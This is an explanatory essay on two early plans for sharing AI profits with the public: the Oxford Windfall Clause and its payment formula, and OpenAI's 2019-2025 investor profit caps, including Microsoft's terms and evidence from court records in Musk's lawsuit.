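# The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap: early plans to share AI profits and what became of them

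## The case for promising to share AI profits in advance

The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap were two early plans to share future profits from artificial intelligence (AI) with the public. Researchers at the University of Oxford set out the Windfall Clause in 2020 as a contract under which an AI firm would donate part of its profits if they ever grew to a sizeable share of the world economy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted its cap in 2019. The cap limited what investors could receive, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. No developer signed the clause, and OpenAI removed its cap in October 2025.

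The people behind these plans were planning for profits on a scale no company has reached. They measured these profits against gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, which now exceeds $100 trillion. *The Windfall Clause*, the Oxford report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), used 1% of GWP in a single year as a rough threshold for "windfall profits". It put Apple's 2018 profits at about 0.06% of GWP, so a firm's profits would have to be about 17 times as large, relative to the world economy, to qualify.

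### Why AI profits might be vast and go to a few firms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospect of machines that far surpass human intelligence, that the owners of capital have long received about 30% of the world's income and workers about 70%. Earlier machines put many people out of work, but new kinds of human work kept appearing.

Whether AI would be different depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one input for another as relative prices change. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that if the elasticity between automated and human labour is below 1, employers still need people alongside the machines, and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, employers can shift towards the machines, and the share of income that goes to wages falls.

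Bostrom considers what would happen if machines could do every job. No employer would then pay a person more than the machine costs to run, and wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. He compares workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Nearly all income would go to capital. Total income would be far larger than today's, but people would receive it in proportion to what they already owned, and many own nothing. Bostrom notes that even in Denmark and Sweden, 30% of people report negative wealth. Because the economy would have grown so much, a small fraction of total income could support everyone.

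A growing capital share would enrich shareholders in general, but for one firm to earn a noticeable share of world output, one or a few sellers would also have to dominate the market. O'Keefe and colleagues gave several reasons to think this might happen. Digital products cost little to supply to one more customer, which favours the largest firm, and some grow more useful as more people use them. If an AI system can apply what it learned in one task to another, a company also gains by combining many kinds of data and lines of business. The result could be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. American antitrust law allows a monopoly won without anticompetitive conduct.

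The 2020 report presented these ideas as conjectures. If skills transfer poorly between fields, AI might produce many separate monopolies, one per industry. Algorithms that need less data would weaken the advantage of size. Economists were far from agreement. AI could also transform the economy without any developer earning a windfall, because when several firms sell close substitutes, competition lowers prices and customers keep most of the gain. As for jobs, Cullen O'Keefe, the report's lead author, cautioned in a 2019 talk that people had often predicted mass unemployment from new machines and had been wrong each time.

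The case for an advance promise holds even if a windfall is unlikely, as long as it is a real possibility, because a signatory owes little or nothing unless the windfall comes.

### Bostrom's principle and the first windfall clause

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a norm he called the common good principle, under which anyone who builds superintelligence should do so only to benefit everyone and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals".

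Bostrom gave a moral reason and a self-interested one for agreeing to share the gains. The moral reason is that anyone who builds such a system puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everyone share in the gains. The self-interested reason is that most people value each further unit of wealth less than the last. In Bostrom's example, they would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. A deal that guarantees everyone some share should therefore suit nearly everyone beforehand. Bostrom admitted that this reasoning has exceptions. No amount of wealth can satisfy several people who each want to be the richest, and the very rich might still value extra wealth if it could one day buy things that are not for sale now, such as a vastly longer life.

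Bostrom suggested that a company could honour the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Profits up to "some very high ceiling (say, a trillion dollars annually)" would go to shareholders as usual, and everything above it would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral standard. The 2020 formula is gentler, with the firm's rate of giving rising in steps to a maximum of half of each additional dollar. The EA Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with proposing the idea first.

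Bostrom put world output at about $60 trillion at the time, so his ceiling was roughly 1.7% of it. The ceiling was only an illustration, and a fixed dollar amount becomes easier to reach as the economy grows and prices rise. In a note, he suggested that the threshold could be set per capita, or that the winner could keep somewhat more than an equal share of the excess to preserve the incentive to produce. He also suggested that states could agree to share any one country's output above, say, 90% of the world total.

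He expected the principle to start as a voluntary moral commitment and later become part of law and treaties, with "specific verifiable requirements". Voluntary statements soon followed. Researchers who signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) agreed that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity", but the principles included no mechanism for payment. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but did not specify how much it would pay, what would trigger payment or who would receive it. In *The Windfall Clause*, a short paper with the same title as the later report, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) observed that people had so far suggested few ways to turn such principles into legal commitments.

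### Why the promise would have to come early

The 2019 paper describes the clause as an "ex ante" commitment, meaning that firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Some firm may one day earn a windfall, but nobody yet knows which.
2. For now, then, each firm's own chance is small and any payment is far off, so the promise costs it little.
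3. Once a firm is clearly ahead, the promise becomes expensive to it, and it will probably refuse.
4. A promise that the firm made early will still bind it when the money arrives.
5. So anyone who wants the promise should get it before a winner is in sight.

The claims about cost are mostly arithmetic. If a firm has a chance *p* of owing a sum *D* in *t* years, and discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*, the promise costs it today

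*p* × *D* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Suppose the sum is a single payment of $100 billion and the discount rate is 10%. A 1% chance of owing it in forty years costs about $22 million today, while a 50% chance of owing it in five years costs about $31 billion, or about 1,400 times as much. The higher probability accounts for a factor of 50 and the shorter wait for a factor of 28.

Company law is another reason to make the promise early. Directors of an American company have a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. They may give the company's money to charity if they can reasonably believe that this benefits the company, for instance by improving its reputation, and courts rarely second-guess them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a windfall promise by its expected cost on the day it is signed. If that is right, directors can sign safely while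 a windfall is remote, but might breach their duty if they sign when one is imminent.

They also thought that people would negotiate better terms while circumstances were "calm" than when some were already much richer and others resentful. One of their historical cases shows how awkward it can be to share profits after they have been made. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian mining company, made so much from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. The company worried about criticism and nationalisation, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

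The rest of the argument is empirical, and parts of it look shaky. The promise is cheap only to a firm that thinks its chances of a windfall are small. Bostrom called adoption "substantially costless" because managers and investors ordinarily give such remote scenarios no weight. That is plausible for an established company with many products, but much less so for a startup whose investors put their money in mainly for a small chance of an enormous return.

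It is also uncertain how suddenly a winner would emerge. In *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage commented that many of Bostrom's proposals assume that machine intelligence becomes easy to improve, which he thought possible but not obvious. If progress is gradual instead, firms would learn their prospects over time, and there would be no clear date when the promise stopped being cheap.

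The argument is probably weakest in its claim that an early promise will hold. Another participant in the same discussion predicted that everyone would favour the common good principle beforehand, but that whoever gained the lead would then decline to share. This commenter thought only a joint project, so intertwined that no party could cheat, would work. Bostrom called the clause a valuable guarantee only "insofar as the commitments could be trusted". A firm that expects to escape its promise later can easily sign at any time, but the public gains nothing from such a promise.

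Advocates of such a promise need to explain how it can be cheap for firms and valuable to everyone else. A firm with a 1% chance of winning has a 99% chance of paying nothing, so the public is well protected only if most of the plausible winners sign. Each firm may then expect to pay little, but together they expect to pay exactly as much as the public expects to receive. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that some benefits, such as less public anxiety about AI and a stronger norm of sharing, do not depend on any payment. They add that shareholders discount distant costs steeply, while society should not discount the harm of a lasting concentration of wealth and power in the same way. The second point seems stronger, because it explains how both sides could gain from a promise about the distant future, provided someone can enforce it.

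### What a firm can promise

A firm can make at least four different promises to "share the benefits" of AI, though people often speak of them as one. Who ends up with what depends a good deal on which promise the firm makes.

A company can promise a share of its profits. Newman's Own, an American food company, gives all its profits to the charitable foundation that owns it. The Windfall Clause would apply the idea only to very large profits. The recipient gets cash, but only in years when the company reports a profit. A fast-growing company that spends everything it earns would owe nothing, even if its shares were worth a lot.

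An AI company can accept **a limit on investors' returns**, as OpenAI did. An investor who puts in $10 million under a cap of 20 times can take out at most $200 million, and the excess goes to a nonprofit. This cap depends on an investor's gain relative to the money invested, whereas the Windfall Clause depends on the firm's profit relative to the world economy. A modest company could therefore hit its cap if its first backers had paid very little for their stakes, while a very large one might never hit it if investors had put in hundreds of billions.

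A company can hand over a block of shares. When Google went public in 2004, it announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. Shares gain value as soon as investors expect profits, so the recipient doesn't have to wait for the profits themselves. But the recipient's fraction of the company shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others.

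Or it can give up some **control over decisions**, such as what the company builds, when it releases a product, and whether it puts safety ahead of revenue. Control can be entirely separate from money, since someone may own many shares that carry no votes, or hold the deciding vote and almost none of the wealth. The Windfall Clause would leave control with the firm, and its designers said they had set aside the question of who should have it.

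A company can place itself under a nonprofit as a commitment about who will control it. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend what it has on its stated purpose. It can control an ordinary company by owning most of the voting shares or by holding the right to choose the board. Its directors are responsible for that purpose, so they can tell the company to forgo profit. But the right to choose the board brings in no income. The nonprofit receives money from the company only through shares it owns or another arrangement, such as a profit cap.

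A public benefit corporation makes a looser commitment. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. They may legally sacrifice some profit for that benefit, but the company does not have to give away any particular sum, and shareholders' returns are not capped.

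## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI made two of these promises, nonprofit control and a limit on returns, when it set up what it called a "capped-profit" company in March 2019. Many of the terms became public only years later, through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against it in 2024.

### Why a nonprofit took on investors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". By 2017 they doubted that donations would cover the cost. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described the ensuing dispute in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (published by FindLaw). Musk proposed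 attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", while the other three seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. Musk, one of the largest donors, left the board in February 2018. His gifts eventually totaled about $38 million.

OpenAI (2019) wrote in its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff over the coming years. Donors get no money back, so few of them give on that scale. Altman, the chief executive, told a conference that October that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). OpenAI was also competing for researchers with companies such as Google, which could pay them partly in shares. A for-profit arm let OpenAI offer something similar.

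An ordinary company could have done all this too. Altman gave his reason for limiting returns in a 2020 remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a public appeal against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes. If OpenAI succeeded, he said, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and no one group of investors should have that. (The light cone is everything that a signal from Earth could ever reach.)

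Some of the founders' motives were financial. Brockman wrote in his private notes in late 2017 that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He later testified that the mission came first for him and money second, according to the deposition excerpted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

### Who controlled the company

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money or work in return for a share of the proceeds. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The nonprofit then moved all its staff and substantially all its intellectual property into the partnership.

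Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's 2018 Charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Altman's draft of the announcement described investors as clear that "they should never expect a profit". The paperwork for OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced the partnership in 2023, likewise allowed the company to spend all its cash on research without owing its members anything. An investor with a 100-times cap therefore had no right to demand any payout.

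The nonprofit chose what OpenAI worked on, but it needed Microsoft's consent to change the terms of the deal. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, described the approval rights that came with Microsoft's upcoming investment. Limited partners voted on "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Their votes were proportional to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

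OpenAI picked its investors and negotiated a cap with each of them. The first round included $50 million from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, $50 million from the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, then an OpenAI board member, and $20 million from the University of Michigan, according to a court exhibit that The Next Web described.

### When the cap would start to matter

OpenAI capped the first round at 100 times the money invested. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, in an example that TechCrunch gave on the day of the announcement, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If *R* is the total that OpenAI pays out on this one stake, then

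investor receives: the smaller of *R* and $1 billion

nonprofit receives: *R* − $1 billion, or nothing if *R* is below $1 billion

Suppose OpenAI pays out $50 million on a $10 million stake. The investor has made five times its money and keeps all of it, as it would with ordinary shares. The same is true at $900 million, or 90 times the stake. The investor's return is capped at $1 billion, and anything above that goes to the nonprofit. The nonprofit therefore gets $500 million of a $1.5 billion payout and $9 billion, or 90%, of a $10 billion payout.

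OpenAI would have to pay out an enormous sum before its first investors reached their caps, and each new fundraising round increased that sum. Khosla Ventures invested at a valuation of $1 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported, so its $50 million bought roughly 5% of the company. Its returns were capped at $5 billion. If Khosla kept receiving 5% of every payout, OpenAI would have to distribute $100 billion before Khosla reached its cap. If new investors reduced its share to 2%, the figure would be $250 billion.

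The cap applied to money that investors received from OpenAI, so a hundredfold rise in the company's valuation did not mean that the first investors had reached their cap. A valuation is extrapolated from the price that the latest buyers paid for a small part of the company. An early investor could sell its stake at a huge gain without the nonprofit getting anything, because the money would come from the buyer.

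The Next Web made a related mistake when it wrote that Michigan's $20 million stake "is now worth two billion dollars". The court exhibit gave $2 billion as the stake's "target redemption value", which is 100 times $20 million. That was the most Michigan could receive under the cap, and it did not depend on how much OpenAI was worth.

### What Microsoft agreed to

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell, and it did. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Fortune (2019) reported at the time that Microsoft was not part of the 100-times round and that later investors would have different caps, but the public did not learn Microsoft's own figure. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted, OpenAI left it out of the announcement at Microsoft's request. The judge's ruling on FindLaw gives the terms of this and the next two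 investments:

| Date of agreement | Microsoft invests | Initial ceiling on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

The total matches the $92 billion target return in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. When Musk's lawyer raised the figure at the trial in May 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative", since the company could have lost everything.

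The multiple of 6 also fits Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now". The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites this remark and points out that no formula linked a new investor's cap to OpenAI's valuation. The post says that calling OpenAI a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with its investors is more accurate than calling it a "capped-profit company".

The court record also shows that in November 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Nadella a much larger figure, saying that returns under OpenAI's planned structure would be "capped at $500B". Heath presents this as the limit on returns from Microsoft's first investment, but the same filing puts that limit at 20 times $1 billion, or $20 billion. The $500 billion was probably an early figure for all investors and employees together.

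Microsoft also received a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI. The 2019 deal made Microsoft the preferred partner for commercialising anything short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing that the 2021 and 2023 agreements widened Microsoft's rights considerably but still excluded AGI. Luciano-Adams (2026), reporting from the trial in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, wrote that the 2023 terms included AGI. The filing seems more reliable here, because Musk's side had every reason to make Microsoft's rights sound as broad as possible.

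Although the exclusion limited what Microsoft could sell, it does not seem to have limited the company's earnings as an investor. None of the published terms would have lowered Microsoft's $92 billion cap if OpenAI's profits came from AGI.

### Who would get paid first

The nonprofit's claim on the excess came last. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes a staged "waterfall" in which early backers and employees held capped rights, Microsoft took most of the near-term money through profit sharing, and the surplus could then go back to the nonprofit's mission. Court evidence covers the stage before that surplus. According to Musk's lawyers, the 2023 terms gave Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received all they were due, a total of $261 billion. That leaves 49% for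 everyone else. The split may have changed along the way, but the full schedule is not public.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the total at $275 billion, including $6.08 billion for the nonprofit. Luciano-Adams reports that the parties reached the smaller number by valuing the nonprofit's intellectual property contribution at $60.8 million and setting its target at 100 times that. In effect, they treated the nonprofit as a first-round investor that had contributed research instead of money. The judge's ruling gives the overall cap as "north of $250 billion" and dates it to 2019, but the figure is so close to the 2023 totals that it may describe the later terms.

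Microsoft's and the nonprofit's targets add up to about $98 billion, which leaves about $177 billion for other investors and employees. The Next Web lists five first-round investors, who put in a total of $133 million. Even at 100 times their investment, they would account for only about $13 billion of the $177 billion. Employees probably held much of the rest, but OpenAI never publicly explained how the employees' caps worked.

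On Schizer's figures, and before any yearly increases, the nonprofit's share would have depended heavily on how much OpenAI eventually paid out:

- Out of $100 billion, the nonprofit would get about $2 billion, or 2%.
- Out of $300 billion, it would get its $6 billion target plus the $25 billion above the total cap, or about 10%.
- Out of $1 trillion, it would get about $731 billion, or 73%.

Schizer objected to the first of these outcomes, asking whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as that of the nonprofit, which had started the enterprise. The answer depends on how likely one thinks the third outcome was. The nonprofit stood to receive most of the value if OpenAI transformed the economy, but very little if it became a large but ordinary technology company.

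### The 20% annual increase

In 2023 *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* was written. The court record has since confirmed the increase for at least one investment. In her ruling, the judge listed as an undisputed fact that the $60 billion cap on what Microsoft could receive from its 2023 investment would rise by 20% a year from January 2025.

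It is less clear how widely the increase applied. The ruling mentions it only for the $60 billion, but reports from the trial by GeekWire and Luciano-Adams apply it to Microsoft's whole $92 billion. Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general.

A ceiling that grows by 20% a year doubles in about 3.8 years. If Microsoft took nothing out, its $60 billion ceiling would reach about $124 billion after four increases and $372 billion after ten.

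All of this growth would come at the nonprofit's expense. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion and the caps had never increased, the nonprofit would receive $225 billion above the caps. After four increases, it would receive about $161 billion if only the $60 billion had grown. If every cap had grown, it would receive nothing above the caps, because they would total $570 billion.

It can be reasonable to let a cap grow, because investors value money that arrives in twenty years much less than money today. A fixed cap therefore encourages them to press for early payouts, when OpenAI might do better to spend on research. Adjusting the cap for inflation and a modest return would solve that problem. But 20% a year is about twice the typical long-run return of stock markets. At that rate, a delay would raise the cap's real value, and the nonprofit would gain from waiting only if the sum available to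 pay out grew even faster.

### What critics said

The most common complaint in 2019 was that a cap of 100 times was too high to matter. TechCrunch wrote that it was understandable that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times would have served many of the same goals. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post drafted shortly after the announcement, the AI researcher Irpan (2020) compared a 100-times return to what early investors in a really successful company make.

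In a July 2019 email to colleagues, which GeekWire published, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than nine in ten listed companies. She doubted that it limited investors much or was very generous. If OpenAI succeeded, she added, Microsoft would earn far more by selling it computing power through Azure, its cloud business, than from any capped return. The cap did not apply to that income, so a company that both invested in OpenAI and supplied it could earn well over the cap.

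OpenAI replied that the multiple was "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and that success would make even this cap look small. TheZvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes Brockman's defence that, if it succeeded, OpenAI would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company".

Rough arithmetic helps in judging the first reply. An investor who wants an average return of 15% a year and expects to wait ten years needs to get back about four times its money on average. If success pays exactly the cap and failure pays nothing, a 100-times cap is attractive to anyone who gives OpenAI at least a 4% chance of success. A 20-times cap requires a 20% chance, and a 10-times cap 40%. In early 2019 OpenAI had no commercial product, and investors may have thought its chance was closer to 4%. But only four months later Microsoft accepted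 a 20-times cap and put in several times as much money as the first round had raised. Microsoft also got a licence and a large cloud customer, so its decision does not prove that purely financial investors would have accepted such a low cap. Still, OpenAI might well have raised the money with a cap below 100 times.

The second reply is fair, but it implies that the cap would help the public only if OpenAI became worth far more than any company in history.

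Secrecy was a more serious weakness, in my assessment of the record as it now stands, than the size of the first multiple.

OpenAI published the 100-times figure but not the total of all the caps. It did not disclose Microsoft's 2021 investment until January 2023, and outsiders learned of the 20% increase from the press. Without these numbers, they could not work out how much OpenAI would have to earn before the excess went to the nonprofit, or tell when that amount rose.

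OpenAI could also change the terms. It wrote in the 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", but said it remained committed to its mission "legally and personally". Microsoft had approval rights and could block changes it disliked, such as a lower cap. The public relied on the nonprofit's board, particularly the directors without a financial stake, to prevent a higher cap. That board was in place when OpenAI agreed to the growing cap in 2023, and a later board approved the removal of the caps in 2025.

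## What a firm would pay under the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause would apply one public formula to every firm that agreed to it, so anyone who knew a firm's annual profit and the size of the world economy could work out what the firm owed. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated its caps with one investor at a time and kept most of them private.

### Who wrote the proposal and who paid for it

Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe wrote the 2020 report at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Staff at the institute had liked Bostrom's idea for some time but had done little with it because they were unsure whether company directors could legally make such a promise. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020),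 O'Keefe recalled that he took up the legal question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that directors could. The rest of the project grew out of that research.

O'Keefe and colleagues list five funders: the Open Philanthropy Project, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI. OpenAI, which might one day owe money under such a clause, also employed O'Keefe by the time the report came out, as he and his co-authors disclosed in a note.

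The authors thought the proposal promising enough to investigate further, but wrote that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted". They were even more tentative about the formula, which they offered as an illustration. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he would be very surprised if it turned out to be the right one.

### The formula

O'Keefe and colleagues call the formula the Windfall Function and set six requirements for it. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a firm has paid what it owes (transparency). The amount owed should depend on the size of the world economy at the time (scale-sensitivity) and be large enough to make a real difference to the problems the clause is meant to address, such as mass unemployment (adequacy). A firm should begin paying small sums before it earns a windfall (pre-windfall commitment). The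 firm should always end up with more money if it earns more (incentive alignment). Its payments should not cripple it in competition with firms that have not signed (competitiveness).

The early payments would give practice to the distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on, while the sums were small. A firm that had already paid for several years would also find it harder to argue in court that it had never meant to bind itself.

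The formula works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the part of the profit that falls within its bracket:

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"Profit" here means income before income tax, ideally for the whole corporate group. A body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for GWP. If *s* is the firm's profit as a percentage of GWP, then its payment, also as a percentage of GWP, is

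0, if *s* is at most 0.1

0.01 × (*s* − 0.1), if *s* is between 0.1 and 1

0.009 + 0.2 × (*s* − 1), if *s* is between 1 and 10

1.809 + 0.5 × (*s* − 10), if *s* is above 10

In the report's first example, a firm's profit equals 2% of gross world product (GWP). The firm owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of the profit between 1% and 2% of GWP. The total is 0.009% plus 0.2%, or 0.209% of GWP, which is about 10% of the firm's profit.

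The second example puts this into dollars. A firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion according to a forecast by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. (All these sums are in 2010 dollars.) The firm's profit is then about 1.9% of GWP, and it owes

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

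The total is $488.12 billion a year, again just under 10% of profit.

*The Windfall Clause* uses 2060 because the median forecast in a survey of AI researchers was that AI would outperform people at every economically relevant task by about then. The paper does not claim that a profit of $5 trillion is especially likely.

### How much the public would get

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that $488 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, and about a tenth of the US federal budget. That is a lot of money for a charity but a modest response to mass unemployment, since dividing it equally among ten billion people would give each about $49 a year. They acknowledge that much of the response would have to come from governments and others.

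Most of the money comes from the 20% and 50% brackets. A firm that earns exactly 1% of GWP, the report's threshold for a windfall, owes only 0.9% of its profit. The average rate rises to about 18% at 10% of GWP. The report describes profits that large as hard to imagine, because even a firm with a very high profit margin of 20% would need sales equal to half of world output.

Firms would owe especially little in the bracket below the windfall threshold. *The Windfall Clause* notes that the bracket's 1% rate matches what a typical large American company already gives away, but companies usually measure their giving against all their profit, while the clause exempts profit up to 0.1% of GWP. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, qualified for this bracket in 2018. It would have owed roughly $250 million, or 0.2% of its profit of about $111 billion.

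OpenAI's profit cap would have given the public much more than the clause on a sum as large as $1 trillion. A company that earned $1 trillion in a $100 trillion economy would owe $9 billion under the clause. By Schizer's figures, OpenAI's nonprofit would have received about $731 billion of a $1 trillion payout, before any annual increases in the caps. One advantage of the clause is that it applies to profit as the firm earns it, while OpenAI's nonprofit had to wait for payouts that the company could postpone.

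Because the payment is tied to GWP, a firm would owe less on the same profit if AI made the whole economy grow faster. *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that the OECD forecast did not allow for such growth. If GWP reached $500 trillion in 2060 instead of $268 trillion, a $5 trillion profit would be exactly 1% of GWP, and the firm would owe $45 billion instead of $488 billion. That makes sense if the aim is to limit one firm's share of the world's income, but less so if the aim is to support people who have lost their jobs, because there could be just as many of them in the richer world.

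Firms would also owe little under the formula if several of them shared the gains. Ten firms that each earned 0.9% of GWP would together owe 0.08% of GWP. A single firm with the same total profit would owe 1.6%, or 20 times as much. O'Keefe accepted in the Future of Life Institute interview that the AI industry as a whole might earn a windfall while no single firm did, and suggested that a modified clause could cover some such cases.

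The formula aligns incentives in the narrow sense that a firm always keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns. The marginal rate jumps from 1% to 20% at the windfall threshold, but the total payment does not, so a firm never loses money by earning slightly more. Large payments would still give it a strong reason to try to escape the commitment. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike imagined a signatory with $11 trillion in annual profits and calculated that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion a year on legal fees to get out. His numbers fit Bostrom's version, in which a firm gives up everything above $1 trillion. Under the 2020 formula, with GWP at its 2018 level, the same firm would owe about $2.8 trillion.

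### What signing would have cost in 2019

Directors who are deciding whether to sign need to know what the promise costs on the day they make it. O'Keefe and colleagues published an estimate in their 2019 paper and repeated it in the report. They took the firm from the $5 trillion example and made three assumptions:

1. In 2019 the firm has a 1% chance of earning that profit by 2060, which they considered optimistic.
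2. If it does, it owes $488.12 billion every year from then on, for ever. If it does not, it owes nothing.
3. Its shareholders discount future money at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors required from internet software companies.

The first payment would fall due after 41 years, so the authors calculated

1% × $488.12 billion × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) = $649 million

The usual method divides by 1.1 for each year instead. Multiplying by 0.9 implies a discount rate of about 11.1%. The difference is trivial over one year but large over four decades. The standard method gives

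1% × $488.12 billion × (1 ÷ 1.1^41 + 1 ÷ 1.1^42 + 1 ÷ 1.1^43 + …) = $1.08 billion

or about two-thirds more.

"The Windfall Clause" aims to show that the cost would not be far outside the range of ordinary corporate giving. The largest corporate donor it cites is Gilead Sciences, a drug company that gave $446.7 million in cash in 2015, or about $414 million in 2010 dollars. The paper describes its estimate as 60% above Gilead's gift, but the corrected figure is about 160% above it.

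That comparison is unfair to the clause, though, because Gilead gave its money in a single year, while the estimate covers every payment the firm would ever make. A firm that spread the $1.08 billion evenly over all future years would pay about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave, so the paper's broader point still holds.

The estimate depends heavily on guesses. The cost would be $10.8 billion if the chance of a windfall were 10%, $7.3 billion if the windfall began in 2040, or about $660 million if it lasted ten years instead of forever. The discount rate may also be too high, because the payments are in 2010 dollars, which already exclude inflation. If the 10% return included inflation of 2%, the right rate would be about 8%, and the cost would be about $2.8 billion.

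The cost of signing is more informative as a ratio, which does not depend on the windfall's probability, its date or the discount rate. The firm in the example gives up $488 billion of a $5 trillion windfall, so signing costs its shareholders just under 10% of what the prospect of that windfall is worth to them. A startup that investors value mainly for that prospect could lose almost a tenth of its value by signing.

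A signatory might not have to disclose the promise in its accounts at first. In the comments on *FHI Report*, the authors' announcement on the EA Forum, a reader named Ramiro wrote that he had asked some accountants about the $649 million example. They thought international accounting rules would probably treat the promise as a remote contingent liability, which a company need not disclose. O'Keefe welcomed the point but said he wanted an accountant to study how to structure the clause.

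### Other ways to set the payment

O'Keefe and colleagues considered several alternatives to brackets based on profit. They called it especially promising to base the payment on a firm's **market value**, the total price of its shares. A firm can lower its reported profit by spending more, but it has much less reason to push down its own share price, because that would anger its shareholders. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he was increasingly inclined to think this was the right approach.

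A clause based on market value instead of profit would require quite different thresholds. A company that investors value at 20 times its annual profit reaches a market value of 1% of gross world product (GWP) when its profit is only 0.05% of GWP, which is less than Apple earned in 2018. *The Windfall Clause* also notes that share prices reflect expected future profits, so a firm could owe a large sum in a year when it made no profit. It would then have to borrow or sell shares to pay.

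That problem would be smaller if the firm made its **payment in shares**. The firm would promise to issue new shares to a nonprofit if the firm's profit or market value passed some level, and it would need no cash to do so. Suppose the firm has 90 million shares and issues 10 million more. The nonprofit then owns 10% of the company and receives 10% of any future dividends, while everyone else's stake shrinks by a tenth.

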